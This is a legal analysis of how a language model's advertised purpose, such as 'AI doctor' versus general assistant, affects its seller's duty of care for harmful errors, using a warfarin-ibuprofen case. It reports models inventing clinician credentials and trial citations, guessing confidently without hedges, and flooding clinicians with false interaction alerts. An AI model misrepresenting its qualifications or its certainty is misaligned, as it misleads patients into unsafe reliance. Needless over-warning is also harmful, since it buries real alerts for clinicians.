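# How a model's advertised purpose should set the standard of care for its errors

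## The question and the legal terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a question or instruction. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train general-purpose models, which are built for many kinds of task rather than one field. They and their customers sell these models under different names to different people. A model's advertised purpose is the use that a seller invites through the product's name, advertising, instructions, examples and other public statements. If the model's wrong answer harms someone, the advertised purpose may affect what the seller owes.

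Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a model whether he can take ibuprofen, a common painkiller, for his sore back. The model wrongly replies that the two drugs are safe together. He takes both and ends up in hospital with a bleeding ulcer, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses ibuprofen as its opening example of a drug that is suitable for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone on warfarin.

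The company sells this model under three labels. Label A is a general assistant, with no claims about health. Label B is a tool for clinicians that cites its sources, so the man's doctor types the question and passes on the answer. Label C is an "AI doctor" for the public. The model and its answer are the same in all three cases. The question is whether and how the label changes the company's responsibility.

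Some existing products come close to each label. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a version of its chatbot for verified American clinicians, with medical search and citations, and adds that clinicians "remain responsible for all care decisions". Doctronic, an American company, presents its chatbot on its website as "your personal & private AI Doctor" and offers help with diagnosis and refills, but the small print states that it does not provide medical advice.

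A general assistant with no connection to health is harder to find. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate health space inside ChatGPT, "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Six months later, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Among people with access to the separate space, over 70% of health conversations took place outside it. OpenAI then let users connect their medical records to ordinary conversations, so someone asking for a recipe may now get an answer that draws on their medication list. People also ask the general assistant about drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported in May on a family's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT recommended a fatal mixture of Xanax and kratom.

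The label also affects who uses the model. A doctor has the training to doubt the answer and, under label B, a citation to check it against, while the man with the sore back has neither. If the company owes more care under one label than another, the reason may be who reads the answer as much as the wording on the website.

### Why the model gets it wrong

Some of a model's errors are invented statements. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text so that its output resembles that text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that this step can be expected to produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof links producing valid statements to sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that produces text can also sort statements, by accepting those to which it gives a high probability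 and rejecting the rest. After some small corrections, the model's error rate in producing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting them. When facts follow no pattern, as with people's birthdays, the model sorts them badly and so also produces false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

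Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most of the usual tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by declining, so developers who tune for high scores end up with a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models that search documents before they answer.

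Health products can make up details that look official. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health chatbots that deal directly with patients, found made-up provider credentials and, in some cases, clinical trial citations with fake index numbers from PubMed, the main database of medical papers.

Oversight explains the warfarin answer better than rarity does, because the interaction is well known. *RxEval* (2026), which tested 16 models on prescribing, describes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both leading models of early 2026, overlooked an allergy or a current medication that the patient's record stated outright. A model may describe the interaction correctly when asked directly and still approve the ibuprofen because it overlooked the warfarin mentioned ten lines earlier.

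Models also err by leaving things out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, following its advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions, such as a test or treatment that the answer never mentioned, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

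A model can also err by answering a question that it should not have answered, at least not yet. Abstention means that a model declines to answer, or sends the user to someone else, because it may be wrong. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about over-the-counter painkillers. For 42 of them, the right response was that the question could not be settled, usually because a fact was missing. One person asked whether to take another 500 mg of paracetamol after the first 500 mg had not helped, but did not say when they had taken the first dose. The weakest model recognised 7% of the 42 questions and the best 79%. The models also approved between 14% and 60.5% of the doses that the product labels prohibit.

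The wording of an answer gives the reader little warning that it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. When the model answered a question without information it needed, it stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 27 of 471 answers.

A model can also err towards caution. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave GPT-5, as it stood in September 2025, the drug lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked for major interactions only. It returned 726 alerts. UpToDate, a standard reference database, listed no interaction for almost half of them, and the model still missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rates as major. A clinician who sees that many false alarms may stop reading the alerts, so a seller cannot make a model safe simply by having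 it warn about everything.

### How a general model becomes a medical product

The simplest way to make an "AI doctor" is to give a general model that name and change nothing else, but most sellers do more. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) describes OpenAI's pattern of building products for particular fields on top of its core models. There are three main ways to build such products.

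A developer can write instructions that the model receives with every question, for example telling it to ask about other medicines before giving advice. This takes almost no effort and has some effect. When Kousar and colleagues added a reminder to check dose, timing and missing information, the models approved fewer prohibited doses, though their overall accuracy sometimes fell.

A developer can also add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents, such as clinical guidelines, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. This is how a clinicians' tool can cite sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that, on 355 examples for which three independent doctors had each named the correct sources, OpenAI's product for clinicians cited those sources more often than human doctors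 did. Wu and colleagues, who do not sell such a product, found that the four clinical retrieval tools in their study made fewer severe errors than the general models. However, retrieval has a weakness that matters in the warfarin case. In the painkiller study, a sheet of drug facts made the models more accurate but could also make them miss that the user had left something out.

The most expensive method is further training on medical material, and the results are mixed. Khosravi and colleagues compared small models on prescriptions for patients with detailed profiles. Google's MedGemma, which has medical training, caught 92% of the unsafe prescriptions, against 75% for a general model of similar size, but it also raised false alarms on 39% of the safe ones, against 10%. Removing the patient's profile hardly changed the accuracy of either kind of model, which suggests that medical training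 had added knowledge about drugs but had not taught the model to check prescriptions against the profile. Training aimed at that check helped both kinds. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger MedGemma against two general models, all three now old. MedGemma did worst at grading the interaction between two drugs and best at finding the dangerous pair in a list of four to six.

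A buyer therefore learns little from the label about the underlying model. OpenAI puts its health training into the models that serve all its users, so a general assistant could have had more medical training than a product with "doctor" in its name. In the warfarin example, the model and its answer are the same under all three labels, so any difference in the company's duties must come from the claim and the audience it attracts.

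### Five legal routes

Five bodies of law can give a seller's claims legal consequences. They differ in who can enforce them and whether anyone has to prove fault.

**Negligence** is the law of carelessness. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the injury. The standard of care is the level of care required, which courts usually set by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. Negligence requires fault, so the man loses if the company tested its model as thoroughly as a reasonable company would and still missed the warfarin error. The label matters here if calling a product a doctor changes what counts as reasonable.

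A **warranty** is a contractual promise about the product, which the seller may make expressly or the law may read into the sale. A warranty of fitness for purpose imposes a duty of result, meaning that the product must do the job the seller supplied it for, however careful the seller was. The buyer can enforce the promise without proving fault. Some legal systems let other people rely on it too, such as members of the buyer's household. The man may still have trouble relying on a warranty if the app was free or if the buyer was his doctor's hospital.

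**Liability for defects** falls on the producer when a product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The injured person can sue without having bought the product and without proving carelessness, but must prove the defect and that it caused the harm. In Britain the main statute is the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The barrister Harry Lambert, in Outer Temple's *The ChatBot will see you now* (2026), points out that the Act takes into account how the producer marketed the product and its instructions and warnings, so a model's advertised purpose is clearly relevant. He also notes a dispute over whether software counts as a "product" under the Act. In many American states the tests for faulty design and missing warnings come close to negligence in practice, so calling this liability "no-fault" is only partly accurate there.

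Under **safety regulation before sale**, a regulator or state-approved body examines evidence about the riskier products before they reach the market. If the maker skips this step, the regulator can order the product off the market or impose penalties, even if no one has been injured. The regulator has to show that the product did not meet the requirements, and carelessness mostly affects the size of the penalty. Patients generally cannot enforce these rules. The seller's claims help decide which requirements apply. Under American medical device law, the requirements depend on the product's intended use, and under EU law, on its intended purpose. The EU's AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, including in promotional material. The same model could therefore need clearance if it is sold as an "AI doctor" but not if it is sold as a general assistant.

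**Rules on deceptive advertising** deal with the claim itself. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, and the states' attorneys general enforce them. In many countries, competitors or consumers can also sue. A regulator normally has to show that the claim would probably mislead ordinary consumers about something that matters to their choice, but does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive or that anyone was harmed. Advertisers must also have substantiation, which is evidence for a factual claim that they hold before making it. Calling a model an "AI doctor" could therefore break the law before any user asks it about ibuprofen. An order to stop using those words would do little for the man in hospital, since these cases seldom lead to compensation for injuries.

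### What the law does and what it ought to do

Existing statutes, rulings and regulators' decisions can show whether a court would now expect more from the seller of an "AI doctor" than from the seller of a general assistant, or that nobody has decided yet. Whether a court should expect more is a policy question that depends on how far people rely on labels, what better testing would cost and how sellers would respond to a stricter rule.

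Legal writing on AI often moves between what the law is and what it should be within a page. Lambert describes what the 1987 Act tells courts to consider, and any reader can check that against the text. He also argues that a company which profits from its users' reliance should carry the burden of that reliance, a claim that no one can settle by reading a statute. Kellar and Wishart, two other lawyers he cites, warn that a court which ignored the benefits of a diagnostic tool could hold back innovation that saves lives. The answers to the two questions can also differ. If a court decides that software is not a product under the Act, the man has no claim for a defect under any of the three labels, but Parliament would still have to decide whether to change the definition.

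## What counts as an advertised purpose, and what a disclaimer takes back

A seller who puts "doctor" in a product's name promises more than one who describes the product as "for health questions." Sellers rarely say how much more, so a court or regulator has to work it out from the wording and then decide whether a disclaimer changes the result.

### From a subject to a figure

The most limited claim a seller can make about a model's purpose is to name a subject. A seller that offers a model "for health questions" invites people to ask about ibuprofen but promises little about the answers. OpenAI made roughly this claim for its separate health space, which it offered for health while ruling out diagnosis and treatment.

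A seller commits to more by naming a task. "Drafts contracts" and "checks your medicines for interactions" each describe a job, and a buyer can see whether the product does it. If the man with the sore back had used a model sold as an interaction checker, it would have failed at the one thing he wanted it to do. But the seller still has not said how well the product does the job. Someone who buys a contract-drafting tool can expect a contract, though perhaps not one as good as a lawyer would write.

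An equivalence claim supplies a standard by comparing the product with a human professional. A seller can make one directly, as in "as accurate as your doctor", or through a name such as "AI doctor". These claims are broad because professionals do many things the seller never mentions. Most doctors would ask a patient what other medicines he takes before approving a painkiller, so a person who reads "AI doctor" may expect the product to ask too.

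A measured claim gives a figure, such as "99% accurate on drug interactions". It is the easiest kind of claim to disprove, though not always the biggest promise. A seller who advertises 80% accuracy has warned buyers that one answer in five will be wrong, while the seller of an "AI doctor" gives no such warning. A figure also depends on the test behind it. The models in the painkiller study often failed to detect that a question lacked a necessary fact, so a seller who tested them only on complete questions could truthfully publish a much better score.

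Many products carry several claims at once. When OpenAI announced that its product for clinicians outperformed doctors on clinical tasks, it was both comparing the product with doctors and reporting a measured result. A company can also add a health claim to a general assistant without renaming it, for example by putting "Can I take ibuprofen with my other tablets?" on the home screen as a suggested question.

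### When praise is too vague to count

Puffery is the legal term for praise too vague, or too obviously exaggerated, for a reasonable buyer to rely on. A seller is not liable for puffery, either as a promise or as a false statement of fact. "The smartest assistant" probably qualifies, because people disagree about how to measure smartness and nobody could prove the statement false. It might not qualify if the seller printed it above a chart of test scores, because buyers could then reasonably take "smartest" to mean "highest score on these tests".

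Courts have long looked at how definite a claim is. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case of 1893, the company had promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed. When a customer fell ill and asked for the money, the company called the promise a mere puff. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the company had advertised that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity.

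"Hallucination-free" is a definite claim that the hallucination rate is zero, so a single invented court case disproves it. A lawyer who knows that language models make things up has all the more reason to pay for a product that supposedly doesn't, which weakens any argument from the seller that nobody would take the phrase literally. The seller has a better argument that "hallucination" is ambiguous, since it could cover only sources that do not exist, or also real sources that the model describes wrongly. But a seller who means only the narrower sense can easily say so.

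"Robot lawyer" is harder to classify. The American company DoNotPay sold its chatbot under this phrase, and the Federal Trade Commission took action over it. A buyer could reasonably expect the product to do what a lawyer would do about a parking fine, even though nobody believes the chatbot is literally a licensed lawyer.

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software steers and brakes while a driver supervises. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, Tesla argued that "no reasonable person" could take the name literally, and the judge rejected the argument. Tesla defended the name "Autopilot" by pointing out that aeroplanes with an autopilot still need a pilot. The judge did not find that name plainly false, but she found it misleading because a reasonable person could think that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant attention. On this approach, a name with one innocent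 meaning can still mislead if buyers could reasonably give it another. "Robot lawyer" and "AI doctor" are closer to "Autopilot" than to "smartest assistant", because they could mislead a reasonable buyer.

### Whose claim is it?

The claims in a company's own product names, advertisements and help pages clearly count as the company's, because it chose the words and earns money from the people they attract. It is less clear whether a claim counts as the company's when someone else makes it.

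Suppose a small firm pays a developer for access to a general-purpose model and sells it as an "AI doctor". The firm made the claim, and its name is the only company name users see. The developer can say that it did not write or approve the product's name, that its terms forbid medical use, and that it cannot monitor every product its customers build. But the developer collects a fee each time someone uses the "doctor", and it may have attracted the firm by publishing the model's scores on medical tests. The case for holding the developer to the claim is much stronger if the developer knew about the name and did nothing, or if it praised the product in its own marketing.

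On some services, users write the description of what a chatbot does. A user of Character.AI, where people create chatbot characters for others to talk to, can describe a character as a psychiatrist. The company's model writes that character's replies, its software recommends the character to strangers, and only the company can stop the character from suggesting doses, which weakens any comparison to a website that hosts other people's words. The company can also point out that most characters are fiction, but a stranger who finds the psychiatrist while searching for help may not know, as its creator does, that it is invented. The company's responsibility should therefore depend partly on how it presents the character to other users.

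The claim may also appear in the model's own output, as when health chatbots in *PatientAgentBench* made up credentials. The company can fairly say that it never decided to make such a statement, and it may have trained the model to avoid it. Users can also get a model to produce almost any statement, and one that comes after the sale cannot have persuaded anyone to buy. But it can still persuade someone to take a pill, and only the company is in a position to answer for it.

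In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The ruling binds no other court and concerned a fare, not a professional qualification, but its reasoning would apply to a model that calls itself a doctor.

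A company that wants credit when its model writes "I am not a doctor" cannot easily disown the model's claim to be "a licensed physician". An exception makes sense when a user tells the model to play his doctor, because he knows the claim came from his own request. The exception should not cover a user who asks whether the model is a doctor and is told yes, because he does not know where the claim came from.

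### What a seller can take back in a contract

Some disclaimers deny the seller's legal responsibility, as in "we accept no liability for errors". Others rule out certain uses of the product, as in "do not use this to check whether medicines are safe together". The law is much stricter about the first kind, especially when someone has been hurt.

In the United States, the main rule on disclaiming warranties is section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales of goods that almost every state has adopted. Whether a chatbot subscription counts as a sale of goods is a separate dispute. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014). Under subsection 1, which covers express warranties, a court must read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent wherever that is reasonable. Otherwise, the disclaimer has no effect.

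Under label B, the clinicians' tool, the company could promise that the model cites its sources and add that doctors must check them. A court could easily give effect to both statements. Under label C, the company sells an "AI doctor" and adds that the product does not give medical advice. It could argue that the product explains medicine in general terms and leaves decisions to real doctors, but that argument would be hard to maintain if the company also advertised diagnoses. Under label A, the company has made no promise about health that a disclaimer could contradict.

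The subsection is subject to the rule that people who have put their final agreement in writing generally cannot use earlier statements to contradict it. A company that states in its terms of service that they are the whole agreement could therefore argue that its advertising never became part of the contract.

A seller can more easily exclude implied warranties, which the law reads into a sale. To exclude the warranty that goods are of ordinary quality, the seller must use the word "merchantability", and any written exclusion must be conspicuous. To exclude the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, the seller must do so in conspicuous writing. Words such as "as is" usually exclude both. Butler Snow, an American law firm, explains that a disclaimer is conspicuous if a reasonable person ought to have noticed it, and that size, contrast and placement matter. Some states protect consumers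 further. FindLaw's *Exclusion or modification of warranties* reproduces Vermont's version, under which a seller of new consumer goods or services cannot exclude these implied warranties.

British law is stricter where someone has been injured. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to escape liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies a similar rule outside consumer contracts, so a hospital's agreement with the seller under label B would not remove the patient's claim. A producer also cannot contract out of liability for defects under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

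British and EU law test other terms in consumer contracts for fairness. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and duties to the consumer's disadvantage. The directive lists terms that limit liability for death or injury among those that may be unfair. However, courts do not normally apply the fairness test to a plainly worded term that defines the main subject of the contract. A company therefore has a reason to write "this service provides general information only" instead of "we are not liable for wrong advice". In Britain, such a term is exempt only if it is prominent enough that an average consumer would be aware of it, and it still cannot remove liability for an injury caused by negligence.

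### Whether a warning can undo an invitation

Even where a company cannot exclude liability, a warning may help show that it did nothing wrong. Harry Lambert disputes this for negligence in his article for Outer Temple. He imagines an app that identifies a cancerous mole as a harmless skin tag, so the user does not see a doctor. In his view, the app has given a diagnosis, and a general disclaimer probably would not protect the developer. He compares it to a surveyor who certifies that a building is sound and then tells the buyer to check the foundations. The buyer hired a surveyor because he could not check them himself, so the warning is useless to him. Lambert concludes that such a disclaimer is incompatible with inviting users to rely on the product.

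Lambert also points out that warnings count under the 1987 Act. If a developer clearly states that its tool only assists a human who must supervise it, a court may therefore find the tool safe when people use it that way. Clear limits inform users, and developers would have little reason to state them if courts ignored them.

The surveyor comparison works best when the user cannot follow the warning. A doctor using label B can open the citation and read it, so a warning to check it is useful. The man using label C cannot judge an answer about drug interactions, but he can phone a pharmacist, which is far easier than inspecting foundations. He would have known what to do and why from "This app has not checked your other medicines, so ask a pharmacist before you take ibuprofen", but not from "Not medical advice". Courts could accept Lambert's argument against general disclaimers and still give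 weight to a specific warning that the user sees in time. A specific warning would also make the product look less like a doctor, which may be why sellers prefer the general kind.

*Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, by the law firm DORDA, argues that a chatbot that analyses symptoms and suggests diagnoses is a medical device under EU law, even if its maker adds a disclaimer that it gives no medical advice. The paper goes further and says that a chatbot's behaviour, not its marketing, determines its intended purpose. That claim is hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act, which includes promotional material in its definition of intended purpose.

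### Disclaimers inside the answers

Most people see a company's terms of service once, if at all, but they would see a disclaimer in an answer just before acting on it. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include one. They collected 500 medical questions commonly searched online, 100 in each of five areas, including drug safety and interactions. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 language models released from 2022 onwards each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

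The only model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one.

The decline is probably real, but the yearly averages depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. The researchers also used the models through developer APIs, so they would have missed any standing notice displayed beneath the text box in a company's app. The newest models in the study are now well out of date.

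For the man on warfarin, the decline in disclaimers hardly matters, because they were rare on drug questions from the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. The 2023 models included none on drug questions.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin). They report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure conflicts with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from that year, which gave disclaimers on 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The average for 2025 must have been several times higher than they report.

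Across all the image models, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers. The researchers consider this dangerous because people may trust a fluent answer too much. They recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. However, they measured only whether disclaimers appeared, not whether anyone acted differently after reading one. Adding "I am not a doctor" to every answer does not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The study did not count advice to see a doctor, which may protect people better than the disclaimers it counted.

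### Tesla's names and its small print

In an *Accusation* (2022) against Tesla, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla had published a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The department alleged that this disclaimer contradicted the names, and that the contradiction was itself misleading and did not cure the violation.

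Tesla tried to have the case thrown out before the evidence was heard. Its lawyers argued that the company's many disclosures prevented anyone from being misled, and that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Judge Juliet Cox let the case continue without deciding either point.

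After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the administrative law judge found both names misleading. According to Electrek, she considered surveys of how people understood Tesla's marketing and called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She rejected the argument about future updates because Tesla had written in the present tense. The California DMV announced in December that it had adopted her findings (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). She had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

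Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it kept its licences. Buyers now see the word "supervised" in the name itself. The equivalent for label C would be to replace "AI doctor" with a name that shows a doctor must check the answers.

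Tesla sued the department that same month to reverse the decision, and news reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling. Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" about their limits (Petrow-Cohen, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*), and that the department never proved that customers were confused. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* points out that Tesla's own poll, used in its defence, found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. The figure supports both sides to some extent, since it suggests that most buyers understood the limits but that the disclaimers failed to reach a large minority.

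The decision is good evidence that a disclaimer does not always correct a misleading name, but it does not settle what the seller of an "AI doctor" owes an injured user. The judge applied California's rules on car advertising and ordered no payments to customers. Private claims over the same names have had mixed results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Stay ADvised* (2024) reported that a class action by Tesla customers could proceed on some of its false advertising claims but not on its warranty claims.

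Customers who sue over advertising may also have to show that they saw it. In October 2026 a federal appeals court overturned an order letting thousands of California buyers sue Tesla together. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that those buyers relied on a statement on Tesla's website that its cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. The judges held that the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the statement, but did not decide whether it was false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. A user who wants to rely on an accuracy figure from a company's website may face the same difficulty. A claim in the product's name avoids much of it, because everyone who opens an app called "AI doctor"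 has seen the word "doctor".

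## Negligence and the standard owed by those who claim a skill

The reasonable-person test for negligence is of little use for skilled work. A reasonable person without medical training, for example, would not prescribe drugs at all. Courts therefore compare someone who claims a skill with people who have it, so a seller's claims can raise the standard of care.

### The skill a person claims

In the United States, the rule appears in section 299A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. Anyone who provides services in a profession or trade must use the skill and knowledge that its members normally have, unless the provider "represents that he has greater or less skill". A dentist who advertises as a root canal specialist must therefore meet a higher standard than an ordinary dentist, and a student who tells patients she is still learning may be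 held to a lower one.

The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient suffered fractures when his doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury to compare the doctor with "the ordinary skilled man exercising and professing to have that special skill". He added that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, even if others disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

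A person can do work that professionals also do without claiming to be a professional. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweller pierced her ears. He had disinfected his instruments, but not as thoroughly as a surgeon would have. The judge held that the jeweller owed only the care of a reasonable member of his trade, and that a customer who wanted a surgeon's precautions should go to a surgeon.

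*Shakoor v Situ* (2000) limits that argument. A man died of liver failure after taking a remedy that a practitioner of traditional Chinese medicine had prescribed for a skin condition. The practitioner had never claimed to be a doctor, so the judge did not hold him to a doctor's standard. But because he practised alongside orthodox medicine, he had to do more than follow the traditions of his own art. He also had to find out whether medical journals had reported that the remedy was dangerous. The practitioner won because the reports did not make the prescription negligent.

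### Applying the rule to the three labels

Under label A, the general assistant, the company resembles the jeweller because it claims no medical skill. The man on warfarin therefore cannot complain that the model fell short of a doctor's standard. But the jeweller still had to take reasonable care when he pierced ears, and a company whose assistant answers drug questions must take some care over the answers. *Shakoor* suggests that this care includes checking the answers against published medical warnings. Standard references warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, so the company could lose even under label A.

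In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It does not bind courts, though they have often cited the group's earlier statements. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce considers developers of narrowly targeted applications likely to be liable for carelessness, but developers of general-purpose models mostly unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

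According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that an injured person may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one. This is a weak defence for questions about drugs, because OpenAI has itself published how many people bring health questions to ChatGPT, and a company should not benefit from failing to test a use that it knows is common. The defence is also stronger for a developer that supplies a model to other firms than for one that runs its own chatbot.

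The taskforce also thinks an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has previously released updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it could discourage developers from fixing faults, but points out that leaving a fault in place also creates legal risks. AI companies change their models often, so many of them could owe a duty on this basis.

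Under label B, the company claims skill in finding and citing medical evidence, and the doctor claims skill in medicine. The company is most naturally compared to the publisher of a drug reference. The doctor must still meet a doctor's standard, and the taskforce considers a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output likely to be negligent. The developer may also owe the patient a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for clinicians to detect. A doctor can easily detect an answer that contradicts its own citation, but would find it much harder to notice that the model has overlooked one drug in a long record.

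The patient may therefore sue two defendants and recover from neither. The doctor can say that she reasonably trusted a tool that is usually right, and the company can say that she should have checked. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, predicts that injured people will regularly lose negligence cases involving people's use of AI. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, proposes treating the doctor and the model as a single unit responsible for the diagnosis. The patient would then not have to work out which of them failed, but a court would still have to divide the damages. English law already helps some patients. The taskforce thinks an NHS hospital could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

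Under label C, the company has claimed a doctor's skill, so the obvious comparison under both *Bolam* and section 299A is with a doctor, who would ask what else the man was taking. The company's best reply is that it sells software and does not practise medicine. But the man asked about his own tablets and received advice about them, as he would have from a doctor. No human professional checked the answer, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the taskforce considers a system's autonomy relevant to its developer's liability. Very few cases about AI liability have reached the courts, so the point remains open.

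A comparison with doctors could also help the company, because the company could then rely on *Bolam*, which protects any practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. If a court treated the company as an ordinary business, following common practice in its industry would not protect it in the same way.

### Choosing a comparator

The choice of comparator matters most when a model makes an error that no human would make. Suppose the model lists ibuprofen among the drugs dangerous with warfarin, and in the next sentence tells the man to take it. A doctor might forget the interaction, but would not state it and immediately ignore it.

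If the court compares the model with a human professional, the man should win easily. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, supports a human standard because models emulate human behaviour, which courts already know how to judge. But this standard excuses errors that people often make and software could avoid. A model can check a long list of medicines for interactions in seconds, so its maker should not escape liability merely because a tired doctor would have missed the same one.

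*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) rejects a purely human standard because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. However, the human standard may rise too, since the "ordinary skilled" doctor may soon be one who uses a good model. The taskforce accepts that a professional could sometimes be negligent for not using AI.

Comparing the company with a **reasonable developer** is closest to existing law. The court would look at how the company chose, tested and monitored its model, with help from experts and industry guidance. The self-contradicting answer is harder to deal with under this standard, because a developer can test a model carefully and still not anticipate it. Abungu (2026) expects the man to argue that anyone could foresee wrong advice about drugs, and the company to argue that nobody could foresee this particular contradiction. Courts usually ask whether the defendant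 could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, which favours the man.

He would still have to find out what the company did wrong during development, and most of the evidence would be on its computers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. He argues that such a malfunction is itself strong evidence that the developer skipped a precaution or released the model despite a known risk. The label would matter under this rule because people may legitimately expect more from an "AI doctor".

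A court could instead compare the model with **other models**. *How Can I Tell If My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* reports that several scholars have proposed a "reasonable algorithm" standard, but that the literature had not addressed how to apply it. Diamantis objects that there are often too few algorithms to provide a baseline. This is less of a problem for chatbots, since researchers now test many on the same cases. In Wu and colleagues' study of specialist advice, the worst system risked severe harm more than eight times as often as the best, a difference its seller would have to explain.

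However, if every leading model sometimes gives contradictory answers about ibuprofen, this comparison excuses all of them. American courts have long resisted that result. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that missed storm warnings because they lacked working radios. Judge Learned Hand held that the industry's usual practice did not settle what was reasonable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

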